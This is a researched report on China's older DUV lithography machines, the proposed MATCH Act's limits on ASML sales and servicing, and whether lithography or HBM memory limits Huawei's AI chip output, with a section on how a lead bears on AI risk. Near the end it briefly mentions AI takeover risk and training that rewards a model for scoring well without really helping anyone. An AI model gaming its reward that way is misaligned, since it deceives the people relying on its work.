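# AI governance researchers on China's older chipmaking machines and its AI chip output

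## How older lithography machines make AI chips, and what export rules allow

Chinese factories make the processors in Huawei's Ascend AI chips with immersion DUV lithography machines, an older type of chip-printing equipment that comes mostly from the Dutch company ASML. Researchers who study computing power as a tool of AI policy disagree about how much it would matter if ASML and its smaller Japanese rival Nikon stopped selling these machines to China and maintaining the ones already there. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would push both companies to do this.

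### From wafer to finished chip

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disk of silicon, and a chip factory (a fab) builds circuits on it one layer at a time. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a film and then with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto the resist. The fab washes away the resist that the light has changed, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from IAPS, a US AI policy think tank. Machines make up 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion that a new fab costs.

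SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the wafers for Huawei's Ascend chips. Each finished wafer carries a grid of identical circuits, which a saw cuts into dies. A packaging firm takes the dies that pass testing and joins one or more of these logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's 910C has two logic dies. HBM is a stack of memory dies placed right beside the logic so that data reaches it fast enough. Memory makers such as China's CXMT also use immersion DUV machines, so both parts of the package depend on the same kind of equipment. One of the main factual disputes about Chinese output is whether logic dies or HBM is scarcer.

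### Why one exposure is not enough

How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the resist and the mask design, and cannot physically go below 0.25 for a single exposure. An immersion DUV machine uses 193 nm light and reaches a numerical aperture of 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The smallest features it can print in a single exposure are therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm.

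That is too coarse for a 7 nm chip. Node names such as "7 nm" stopped describing real dimensions long ago, so the relevant measure is the metal pitch, the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the smallest pitch at 40 nm for the 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Half of that is wire and half is gap, so the machine has to print lines 20 nm wide. EUV machines can print these lines in one exposure. Their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and with the usual aperture of 0.33 the formula gives a minimum of about 10 nm.

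Multipatterning lets an immersion machine make patterns finer than it can print in one exposure. A fab can print and etch every second wire, then print the wires in between. Or it can print a coarse set of lines, grow a thin wall on both sides of each line and strip the original lines away, leaving two lines for every one printed. Doing this twice leaves four, a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning. Either way, the light only has to print a pattern two or four times coarser than the final one. The table gives the k1 that an immersion machine would need in each case, calculated from SemiAnalysis' pitches. A k1 below 0.25 is impossible.

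| TSMC process | Smallest metal pitch | k1 with one exposure | k1 with lines doubled | k1 with lines quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 64 nm | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 7 nm | 40 nm | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 5 nm | 28 nm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Doubling is only just enough for 7 nm, while quadrupling is enough by a wide margin. SemiAnalysis reports that both TSMC and SMIC reached 7 nm by quadrupling, without EUV. The last row also shows that immersion machines can in principle reach 5 nm.

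Printing a layer in several exposures slows production and spoils more chips. A layer that needs three exposures occupies the lithography machine three times, so the same number of machines can process only a third as many wafers for that layer. Quadrupling needs fewer exposures than its name suggests, because deposition and etching machines do much of the extra work, but the fab still has to print further patterns to cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps. Each exposure must also line up with the earlier ones. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay", and when lines are 20 nm wide, an error of a few nanometres can ruin the circuit.

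The added defects reduce yield most for large dies, and AI chips have very large dies. A common first approximation for the share of working dies is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose, for illustration, that extra passes raise D from 0.1 to 0.2 (these are not SMIC's figures). The share of working dies then falls from about 90 percent to 82 percent for a phone-sized die of 1 cm², and from 55 percent to 30 percent for an AI die of 6 cm², before the maker salvages any partly working ones. SemiAnalysis calculates that doubling lithography costs on a 14 nm-class process would add only about 19 percent to the price of a wafer, but this per-wafer figure leaves out the slower output of each machine and the dies that fail.

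### What China can buy, and what it can keep running

In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML, the only maker, has never shipped one there. Immersion DUV machines fall under several overlapping sets of rules. IAPS describes US controls on particular machines, buyers (including Huawei) and uses, such as making advanced AI chips. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US also claims authority over equipment made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan have their own licensing systems.

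Under Dutch rules dating from 2023, ASML in practice cannot sell China its newer immersion models, from the NXT:2000i upward. It may still sell machines of the older NXT:1980 series to approved buyers who make older kinds of chip. Both have the same wavelength and aperture, so the formula gives them the same resolution. They differ in speed and overlay, which makes an NXT:1980 somewhat worse for 7 nm work, though still capable of it.

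The rule therefore depends on where a machine ends up, which is difficult to police. IAPS says Huawei has used large networks of affiliated companies to obtain immersion machines that are still legal to ship. US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect a Chinese fab. A buyer also doesn't have to lie at the time of purchase, because a fab can use a machine to print older chips for two years and then move it to a 7 nm line. In early 2023 SemiAnalysis counted more than a hundred DUV machines at SMIC alone and estimated that SMIC could rearrange them to process well over 100,000 7 nm wafers a month. That estimate is an upper limit because it assumes SMIC gives up its other products, but it indicates how much equipment was in China before the Dutch rules took effect. China has continued to buy machines since then. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the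 MATCH Act, refers to hundreds of imported DUV machines.

A ban on sales does not stop companies from servicing machines that China already owns. SMIC's 7 nm lines run on scanners of the NXT:2000i class, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. ASML can no longer sell those scanners to China, but it can still service them. US rules forbid the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron continue to do so, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. ChinaTalk describes the work as constant, with full-time company staff at the fabs to calibrate the tools and replace worn parts, including the lasers that produce the ultraviolet light. Ending this servicing would therefore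 affect this year's production as well as future expansion, unless Chinese engineers and parts suppliers could take over the work.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The early text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), works in two ways.

One is a ban on "chokepoint" equipment, meaning types of machine that China does not itself make in volume at comparable quality. It applies to every buyer in China except fabs that foreign companies already own and run. The draft puts every immersion DUV machine on the list "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so the NXT:1980 and the NXT:2000i would no longer be treated differently.

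The other is a ban on specific companies. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) lists five: SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong. Their fabs would lose access to foreign equipment and servicing. The House draft defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training. It also extends these restrictions to Chinese makers of chip equipment.

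Most of the equipment in question is Dutch or Japanese, so the bill depends on allies adopting matching controls. They would have 150 days to do so, and US officials could extend that once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was clearly making progress. After that, the US would apply its own rules to the allies' machines through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. According to the draft, China could use any delay to stockpile. The draft also has an expiry date five years after enactment, so ChinaTalk's description of the controls as close to permanent does not fit that early text well.

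The sponsors soon scaled back the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported on 16 April that a substitute text dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make to carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Tom's Hardware points out that this concession is smaller than it looks, because existing US rules already restrict those tools when they are bound for advanced fabs. The substitute kept the immersion DUV ban. Servicing at the covered fabs would still need a licence, but officials would no longer have to refuse every application. Accounts differ on which companies the bill still names. Tom's Hardware reports that all five remain, whereas Reuters, which saw the draft, and ChinaTalk, which wrote after the committee vote, mention only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Any advanced Huawei fab would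 probably be covered anyway, since the bill also applies to advanced Chinese fabs in general.

At the start of December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (TrendForce, *USMCA Enters Annual Review*), but neither chamber has voted on it as a bill of its own. Its supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. In July the Senate's managers planned to include the MATCH Act in their package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website. Democrats then blocked debate on the whole bill because they objected to the war in Iran and to the cost. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A month later three conservative groups wrote to House leaders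 asking for the chip measures in the final text. One of the groups, American Compass, says in its summary of the letter that the measures are in the Senate package, which suggests that the House bill lacks them. Semafor, which first reported the letter, adds that the White House opposes the measures.

The House and Senate versions of the MATCH Act appear to differ on servicing. The Senate bill as introduced cuts off "all foreign exports, servicing, and technical support" to the named firms' fabs, according to Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). The House substitute lets officials grant licences. ChinaTalk calls the two versions identical in substance, which is hard to reconcile with this difference unless the Senate text has also softened. Press reports from November don't settle the question. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US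 bill to curb ASML sales*, says the bill would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, says only that it would tighten the rules. The difference between the versions matters a good deal because, under the softer wording, a US administration that dislikes the bill could let much of the servicing continue.

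The Dutch government has rejected both versions of the bill, mainly because it objects to American law applying outside the United States. In mid-November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might end up unable to do business in China at all. China is expected to account for about 20 percent of the company's sales this year, according to Quell. Sjoerdsma, who had travelled to Washington in June to lobby against the bill, said it was not certain to pass but that the cabinet was preparing in case it did.

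## The researchers' positions, and why they think the question bears on AI risk

Several US think tanks want to stop the sale of immersion DUV machines to China, and most of them also want ASML to stop servicing the machines already there. Erich Grunewald, who studies AI chip policy, supports tighter equipment controls but thinks other shortages limit China's AI chip output first. An anonymous lithography engineer opposes ending either sales or servicing outright, arguing that ASML's departure would leave its technology in Chinese hands.

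### The case for ending sales and servicing

AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a country that can't make them has to keep buying or smuggling replacements. A lithography machine can print chips for decades. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says "Chips matter, but the machines that make them matter more." Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, likewise told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that the US has tried to deny China advanced chips but has failed to deny it "the machines that make the machines".

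CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues that the US should worry about China's AI chips, even though Huawei's are much weaker than Nvidia's, because China can make up in numbers what its chips lack in quality. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares the two companies' published plans and finds that the best American chip, now about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Weaker chips use more electricity for the same work, but China is adding new energy sources ten times faster than the US. It has also been buying the machines it would need to make more chips. McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) counts 90 immersion machines bought from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

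The most detailed proposal is *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend three measures. First, regulators would define restricted machines by measurable performance, such as aperture and overlay, regardless of what the buyer promises to make. Second, they would refuse every buyer in China by default, so that using a front company would gain nothing. Third, allied firms would stop servicing any machine in China that meets the technical threshold, whoever owns it. Without this last measure, they warn, the existing fleet "could remain operational indefinitely".

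Technical thresholds have a poor record, however. In *Litho World & Commerce*, the lithography engineer Lithos Graphien (2023) explains why those in the 2022 US rules failed. The US restricted machines with a resolution of 45 nm or finer but told exporters to calculate resolution with a k1 of 0.35. For immersion machines, that gives 0.35 × 193 nm / 1.35, or 50 nm, so the rule covered none of them, although they can print 38 nm features.

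Overlay limits have a different weakness. A fab can improve its overlay by sending a wafer back to the same machine for every critical layer, running that machine more slowly, measuring more often and redoing bad exposures. Chinese fabs have been willing to pay for this. The MATCH Act avoids the problem by covering every immersion machine. Fedasiuk and Torres would exempt some of them but give no numerical threshold.

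Their estimate of Chinese capacity also weakens their case for banning sales of new machines. They calculate that the roughly 90 machines bought in 2024 could process several million 7 nm-class wafers, far more than Huawei needed for its 2025 chips. The figure is generous because it assumes the machines run at full speed all year without stopping. But if it is even roughly right, China already has more machines than it can use for AI chips, and a ban on new sales would change little for some time. Most of the early effect would have to come from the ban on servicing.

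McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes furthest. Speaking in a personal capacity at the same hearing as Ball, McGuire called equipment controls "the single most decisive leverage point" the US has in its technology competition with China. The proposed ban would cover all DUV lithography machines and all other tools that can process 300 mm wafers. All advanced chips start on wafers of that size, but so do most chips of the 90 nm generation and later, which go into cars and appliances. McGuire wants to slow China's production of those too, because Chinese factories made 34 percent of the world's older types of chips in 2023 and forecasters expect 47 percent by 2027.

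McGuire proposes a way to restrict servicing that needs no new law. The Commerce Department would declare that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired equipment in breach of export rules. An existing provision would then let the department require a licence from any company, American or foreign, that services equipment in those fabs. McGuire expects China's advanced production to degrade as a result, and doubts that China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML. CNAS says the loss of maintenance would "significantly degrade" the fleet "in just a year".

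These authors admit that ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would lose sales, the Dutch would be angry, and China would retaliate. CNAS adds that Washington is in a weak position to ask for sacrifices while American companies are still allowed to sell some advanced AI chips to China, and it wants the US to tighten limits on those sales too.

Critics also object that a ban would push China to build its own machines. CNAS replies that it is too late to prevent this, because China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips for more than a decade. In the later article, CNAS argues that sales and servicing already help China copy the equipment, since Chinese engineers learn from the foreign companies that install and maintain it. The anonymous engineer believes nearly the opposite, that ASML's presence keeps its secrets safe.

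The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, took a narrower position in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). It called for an end to all immersion DUV exports and stricter checks on HBM sales, but did not discuss servicing. Tim Fist, who wrote the report with Adamson, Khan and others, was IFP's director of emerging technology policy and an adjunct fellow at CNAS in mid-2025, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). IFP later endorsed the whole MATCH Act, including its provisions on servicing, in a statement released by the Office of Senator Andy Kim. Saif Khan, a former National Security Council official, endorsed it separately.

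Ball's testimony covers machines and their components but not servicing. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow, backs the bill partly because "high-precision maintenance is what allows such equipment to keep running". The IAPS explainer identifies sales of older immersion machines as a gap in otherwise effective controls, but it neither proposes a ban nor mentions servicing.

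| Author or body | Sales of immersion machines | Servicing in China |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and Torres | End them above a technical threshold | End it above the same threshold |
| CNAS | End them | End it |
| McGuire | End them, with all other 300 mm tools | Require a licence at advanced fabs |
| Foundation for American Innovation | End them | End it at the named companies' fabs |
| IFP | End them | Restrict it, through its endorsement of the MATCH Act |
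| Ball | Close the gaps | Not discussed |
| IAPS | Calls them a gap, proposes no ban | Not discussed |

The position of Lennart Heim, a well-known researcher on computing power and AI policy, is less clear. His profile page at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, lists roles there and at RAND. The publications it features are about safety frameworks and sharing the benefits of AI, and they don't indicate his view on lithography.

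### The case that other limits come first

The number of AI chips China can make depends on whichever is scarcest: logic dies, HBM or packaging. Grunewald and the research group Epoch AI think lithography is not the main limit on Chinese output at present. If HBM is scarcer than logic dies, taking lithography machines away from logic lines doesn't reduce the number of finished chips until logic dies become as scarce as HBM.

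This is compatible with tighter equipment controls. CXMT needs immersion machines to expand its memory production, and once it has expanded, the number of logic dies could become the limit on AI chip output. But the size and timing of the controls' benefit change. A sales ban passed now would mostly restrict what China can build in later years, and HBM smuggling might deserve more attention in the meantime.

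Researchers who want tighter limits on sales disagree about which bottleneck matters most. Fedasiuk and Torres call logic the "most consequential" of China's bottlenecks, while IFP describes HBM as a chief bottleneck for Huawei.

### The case for keeping ASML in China

In November 2026 an engineer with 30 years in lithography published *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a long attack on the MATCH Act. The engineer estimates that about 350 advanced lithography machines are running in China, worth more than $25 billion in total. If ASML had to abandon them, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the maintenance, dismantle the machines part by part and collect the data they produce in operation. Even the fabs that own the machines can't currently see those data, which ASML uses to improve its designs. The engineer thinks the US would temporarily reduce China's chip output but permanently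 lose its control over the technology.

The engineer, @lithos_graphein, also rejects the urgency behind the bill, writing, "Time is Washington's friend." The engineer argues that China will not develop advanced lithography quickly and that the chips it can make with its present machines will become obsolete.

The engineer still supports limiting China's advanced production and promises a second article with a plan to do so by other means. In 2023 Lithos Graphien, who is apparently the same person, called tighter US limits on scanner performance "a big improvement". Such limits let ASML stay on site and keep control of its software, while the MATCH Act could force it out. The engineer's position is hard to compare with the others until the alternative plan is public. Because the engineer is anonymous, readers also cannot check for a commercial interest in continued sales.

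### From fewer machines to lower AI risk

The connection to AI risk depends on several steps. If China has fewer working chipmaking machines, it makes fewer AI chips. Its companies then have less computing power, so they train weaker models or reach the same level later. Grunewald estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. A longer lag might give the leading developers more time to make their systems safe.

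China also gets computing power from abroad, which weakens the early steps of the argument. In October 2025, IFP forecast that in 2026 China would make the equivalent of about 630,000 Nvidia H100 chips, measured by arithmetic performance, and smuggle in the equivalent of just over a million more. On those assumptions, the US would obtain 11.7 times as much new AI computing power as China. IFP's figures imply that this ratio would rise to about 19 if China's own production fell to zero and smuggling continued, and to 31 if smuggling stopped and production continued. Ending smuggling would therefore widen the American lead more than closing every Chinese AI chip line. Legal sales matter even more, since approving a reduced version of Nvidia's then-newest chip for China cut the ratio to 4 or less in IFP's scenarios. If Chinese production grows faster than IFP forecast, the fabs would matter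 more than these figures imply.

The link between computing power and models is also open to dispute. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-policy institute, argues in a comment that controls on AI chips will largely fail because the technology has outgrown a "hardware-centric approach". The comment does not address lithography, but if it is right, it also weakens the case for equipment controls. IFP, however, points out that Chinese technology companies repeatedly name the shortage of chips as their greatest obstacle.

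None of the think-tank texts above argues that a longer Chinese lag would make AI safer, so readers who worry mainly about humans losing control of AI have to make that connection themselves. Fedasiuk and Torres, McGuire, Ball, IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation base their arguments on American technological leadership. CNAS discusses the dangers of Chinese military use of AI and of China's cooperation with Russia. IAPS mentions commercial and military uses, including cyber warfare. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco explains that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the MATCH Act because American leadership "is at risk".

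A developer that is seven months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to seven months testing a model, or fixing one that behaves dangerously, without falling behind, while one that is level with its rival falls behind as soon as it stops. A large lead would also mean that fewer companies and governments had to agree before everyone at the frontier slowed down.

But the advocates of a lead mostly want to use it to speed up AI development. IFP says the US could use its extra computing power to train more capable models, explore more research ideas, support more frontier companies and run more AI agents. Chatham House likewise describes the purpose of chip controls as giving the US more time to advance its own AI. Having more frontier companies in the US would also make it harder for any one of them to pause, because its closest competitors would be American and a lead over China wouldn't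 protect it from them.

A ban could also make cooperation with China harder. ChinaTalk notes that the Trump administration is negotiating with Xi Jinping on subjects that include AI, and that the MATCH Act would stop it from offering equipment as a concession. ChinaTalk counts this as an advantage, since China could no longer bargain the controls away. But it would also remove one of the few things Washington could offer China in return for joining an agreement to slow dangerous AI development. CNAS expects China to retaliate, as do Fedasiuk and Torres, and that would also make an agreement harder to reach. If China were far behind, it might be more willing to accept limits on both sides, but it might equally refuse an agreement that kept it in second place.

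A longer lead would help with safety only if American developers or their government chose to use the extra time for safety work, and the proposals for equipment controls include no commitment to do that.

### Whether equipment controls would act in time

Even if a lead were used for safety work, it would help only if it came before AI systems became dangerous. Grunewald estimated in an online debate that changes to export rules made in 2025 could begin to affect Chinese models in 2027 if they applied to finished chips, but only around 2030 if they applied to chipmaking equipment. The equipment rules would take longer because new machines take time to install, and the chips they make take more time to reach data centres.

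Grunewald was answering a critic who argued that if powerful AI is close, decisions about chip factories come too late to matter, and that if it is far off, the countries that use AI best will gain more than those that make the chips. The critic conceded that controls on finished chips probably matter, but still held that equipment controls would come too late, because people who expect AI to transform research by 2029 or 2030 expect the decisive events to be under way by then. The critic also thought that global cooperation against loss of control would be the most useful measure in so short a time, and that disputes over hardware would damage it. Grunewald's case for equipment controls concerns Chinese computing power in the 2030s and even the 2040s.

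The objection is strongest for people who expect danger soonest. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. If Congress passed the MATCH Act in January 2027, allies would have until June to adopt matching controls, or until September with the extension. If CNAS is right about maintenance, China's machines would then deteriorate over the year to autumn 2028. Fewer chips would reach Chinese data centres some months later, when less than a year of Christiano's three-year period remained. A ban on new sales alone would probably have almost no effect within that period, because China already owns so many machines.

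Christiano is also concerned about how developers train AI in general, because training can reward a model for scoring well without really helping anyone. American companies lead the field, so slower progress in China would reduce that danger only if it led those companies to take more care.

The case for each proposal therefore depends on when powerful AI is expected. Someone who expects it within about three years has little reason to care about a sales ban and should concentrate on restricting servicing, the only equipment measure that might work fast enough. For someone who expects it in the late 2030s, a sales ban has time to work, but Chinese toolmakers also have time to learn from the machines ASML leaves behind, as the lithography engineer fears.

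## Whether lithography or memory limits China's AI chip output

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM alongside its two logic dies, so the number Huawei can finish in a year is:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Grunewald's forecast for 2026 has far more logic dies than HBM to go with them.

### A worked example for 2026

Grunewald assumes that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month, that Huawei gets 75 percent of them, and that half of Huawei's share goes into AI chips. That leaves 22,500 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips, or 270,000 a year. Each die covers about 666 mm², so a 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80. At yields of 35 to 65 percent, between 28 and 52 of those work. Grunewald estimates about 9.4 million working dies for the year, or 35 per wafer.

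For memory, Grunewald uses either 2 million or 7 million HBM stacks, and assumes that 70 percent of assembled packages work.

| Input | Supply in 2026 | Enough for | Finished 910Cs after packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 9.4 million | 4.7 million chips | 3.3 million |
| HBM, higher figure | 7 million stacks | 875,000 chips | 610,000 |
| HBM, lower figure | 2 million stacks | 250,000 chips | 175,000 |

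Even with 7 million memory stacks, Huawei would use only 1.75 million logic dies, about 19 percent of the supply. If SMIC lost a quarter or even half of its advanced wafers, Huawei would still finish the same number of AI chips in 2026. The supply of dies would have to fall by more than 80 percent to reduce that number, or by about 95 percent in the lower memory case.

This result doesn't depend much on the assumptions about SMIC. If Ascends got 10 percent of SMIC's advanced wafers instead of Grunewald's 37.5 percent, there would still be 2.5 million dies. With the full 270,000 wafers, the yield would have to drop to about 8 percent before logic became the limit.

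### What Huawei built in 2025

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, describe the same imbalance a year earlier. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends because Huawei lacked the HBM for more. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but at most 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

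They also point out that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This suggests that memory is the tighter limit, though China may have asked only for what it thought it could get.

Both the dies and the HBM came largely from abroad in this period. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that these yielded more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. The 2025 total of 805,000 chips needed about 1.5 million dies, so this stockpile could in principle have supplied all of them. Chinese buyers also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them.

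The TSMC dies may also explain why estimates of Huawei's output have differed so much, since a count based only on SMIC's production would miss every chip built on a TSMC die. A figure of 200,000 Ascends circulated in 2025, and Patel and colleagues rejected it as far too low. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had cited a report of the same number for 2024, counting only the 910B. Epoch AI's later study estimates 800,000 Ascends for 2025.

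By September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. Since then, Huawei has had to rely on SMIC for nearly all its logic. Chinese lithography therefore matters more than it did in 2025, even if it isn't yet what limits AI chip output.

### How Huawei reached 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, more than twice Grunewald's higher memory case. Half of them use no HBM. The last column of the table is calculated from the chips' rated speeds, with the 910C counted as 0.77 of an H100, the rate implied by ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The column adds up to 870,000 H100 equivalents, close to Epoch's total of 880,000.

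| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones. The chip moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei sells it for "prefill", the stage at which a language model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The scarce HBM goes into the 950DT, which is for the stage at which the model writes its answer. Patel and colleagues underestimated how much Huawei could achieve by designing a chip around the memory it had. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and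 had predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei would not reach even a million chips in 2026.

Phone-type memory isn't scarce on this scale. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives a density for CXMT's memory dies, which suggests that 750,000 950PRs need only about 1 percent of CXMT's wafers. Something else must limit output of the 950PR. Epoch doesn't identify it, but it could be logic dies, packaging, or the number of customers with a use for such a chip.

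Logic production looks unlikely to be the limit on Grunewald's figures. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each. If die and packaging yields match those in Grunewald's model, all 1.5 million of Epoch's Ascends would take about 84,000 of the 270,000 wafers Grunewald allots.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the least certain part of Epoch's estimate. They need nearly a million HBM stacks, since each 950DT has four. In late November 2026, Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has started making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM.

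Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) adds that only 20 to 30 percent of this HBM3E works, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. One Reuters source said the product performed more like the previous generation in tests. CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers couldn't get enough memory to raise their output. Huawei and three other Chinese chip companies had raised prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs climbed. If Epoch's figure for Chinese HBM is too high, memory is an even tighter limit than its study suggests.

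Foreign HBM will also contribute less once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026. So in 2027 Huawei will have to replace most of the HBM supply for those 430,000 910Cs with Chinese or newly smuggled HBM.

### China's share of computing power

Grunewald's median forecast for Ascends in 2026 is 40,000 equivalents of the B300, a recent Nvidia chip. That is roughly 100,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the conversion rate. Epoch's total of 880,000 is much larger, but it includes chips with foreign HBM and chips with none. The 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM come to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and the lower case in the worked example gives about 135,000. Both figures are within the range of Grunewald's forecast.

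These estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Grunewald's figures of 60,000 wafers and 2 million stacks both match SemiAnalysis' forecasts, and Epoch takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about CXMT, all three estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Published percentages for China's share are shares of different things:

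| Source | Share | What it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Just under 4% | All Huawei Ascends | Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 0.5% | Ascends with Chinese HBM only | Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI, 2028 | About 1% | Ascends with Chinese HBM only | Nvidia's output |
| IAPS, 2026 | 1–2% | AI chips made in China | All US companies' output |
| ChinaTalk, total so far | About 14% | Chips in China or rented abroad | All chips from leading designers |

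Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. IAPS's comparison includes Google and other American AI chip designers as well as Nvidia, and Chinese designers as well as Huawei. IAPS doesn't say whether it counts chips made in China with Korean memory.

ChinaTalk's share is much larger mainly because it includes imported, smuggled and rented chips. Of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents it attributes to China, Chinese-designed chips provide about 900,000. Chinese companies rent more than a million in foreign data centres, though this is the estimate's least certain number. Grunewald likewise expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, mostly legal imports from Nvidia, compared with the 40,000 from Ascends.

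All these figures compare only arithmetic speed. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output with Chinese HBM, measured by memory bandwidth, at 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

### Whether SMIC's newest process suits AI chips

The surplus of logic dies would disappear if SMIC could not make AI dies at a reasonable yield. Its newest process, N+3, is an improved version of its 7 nm technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner took the same processor apart and measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 process. To reach this density, SMIC needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while N6 needs only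 double patterning.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* argued in March 2026 that the N+3 process would not be viable for data-centre chips, because it is new and AI dies are much larger than phone dies. Yet according to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3, and the 950PR was already in mass production in the first quarter of 2026.

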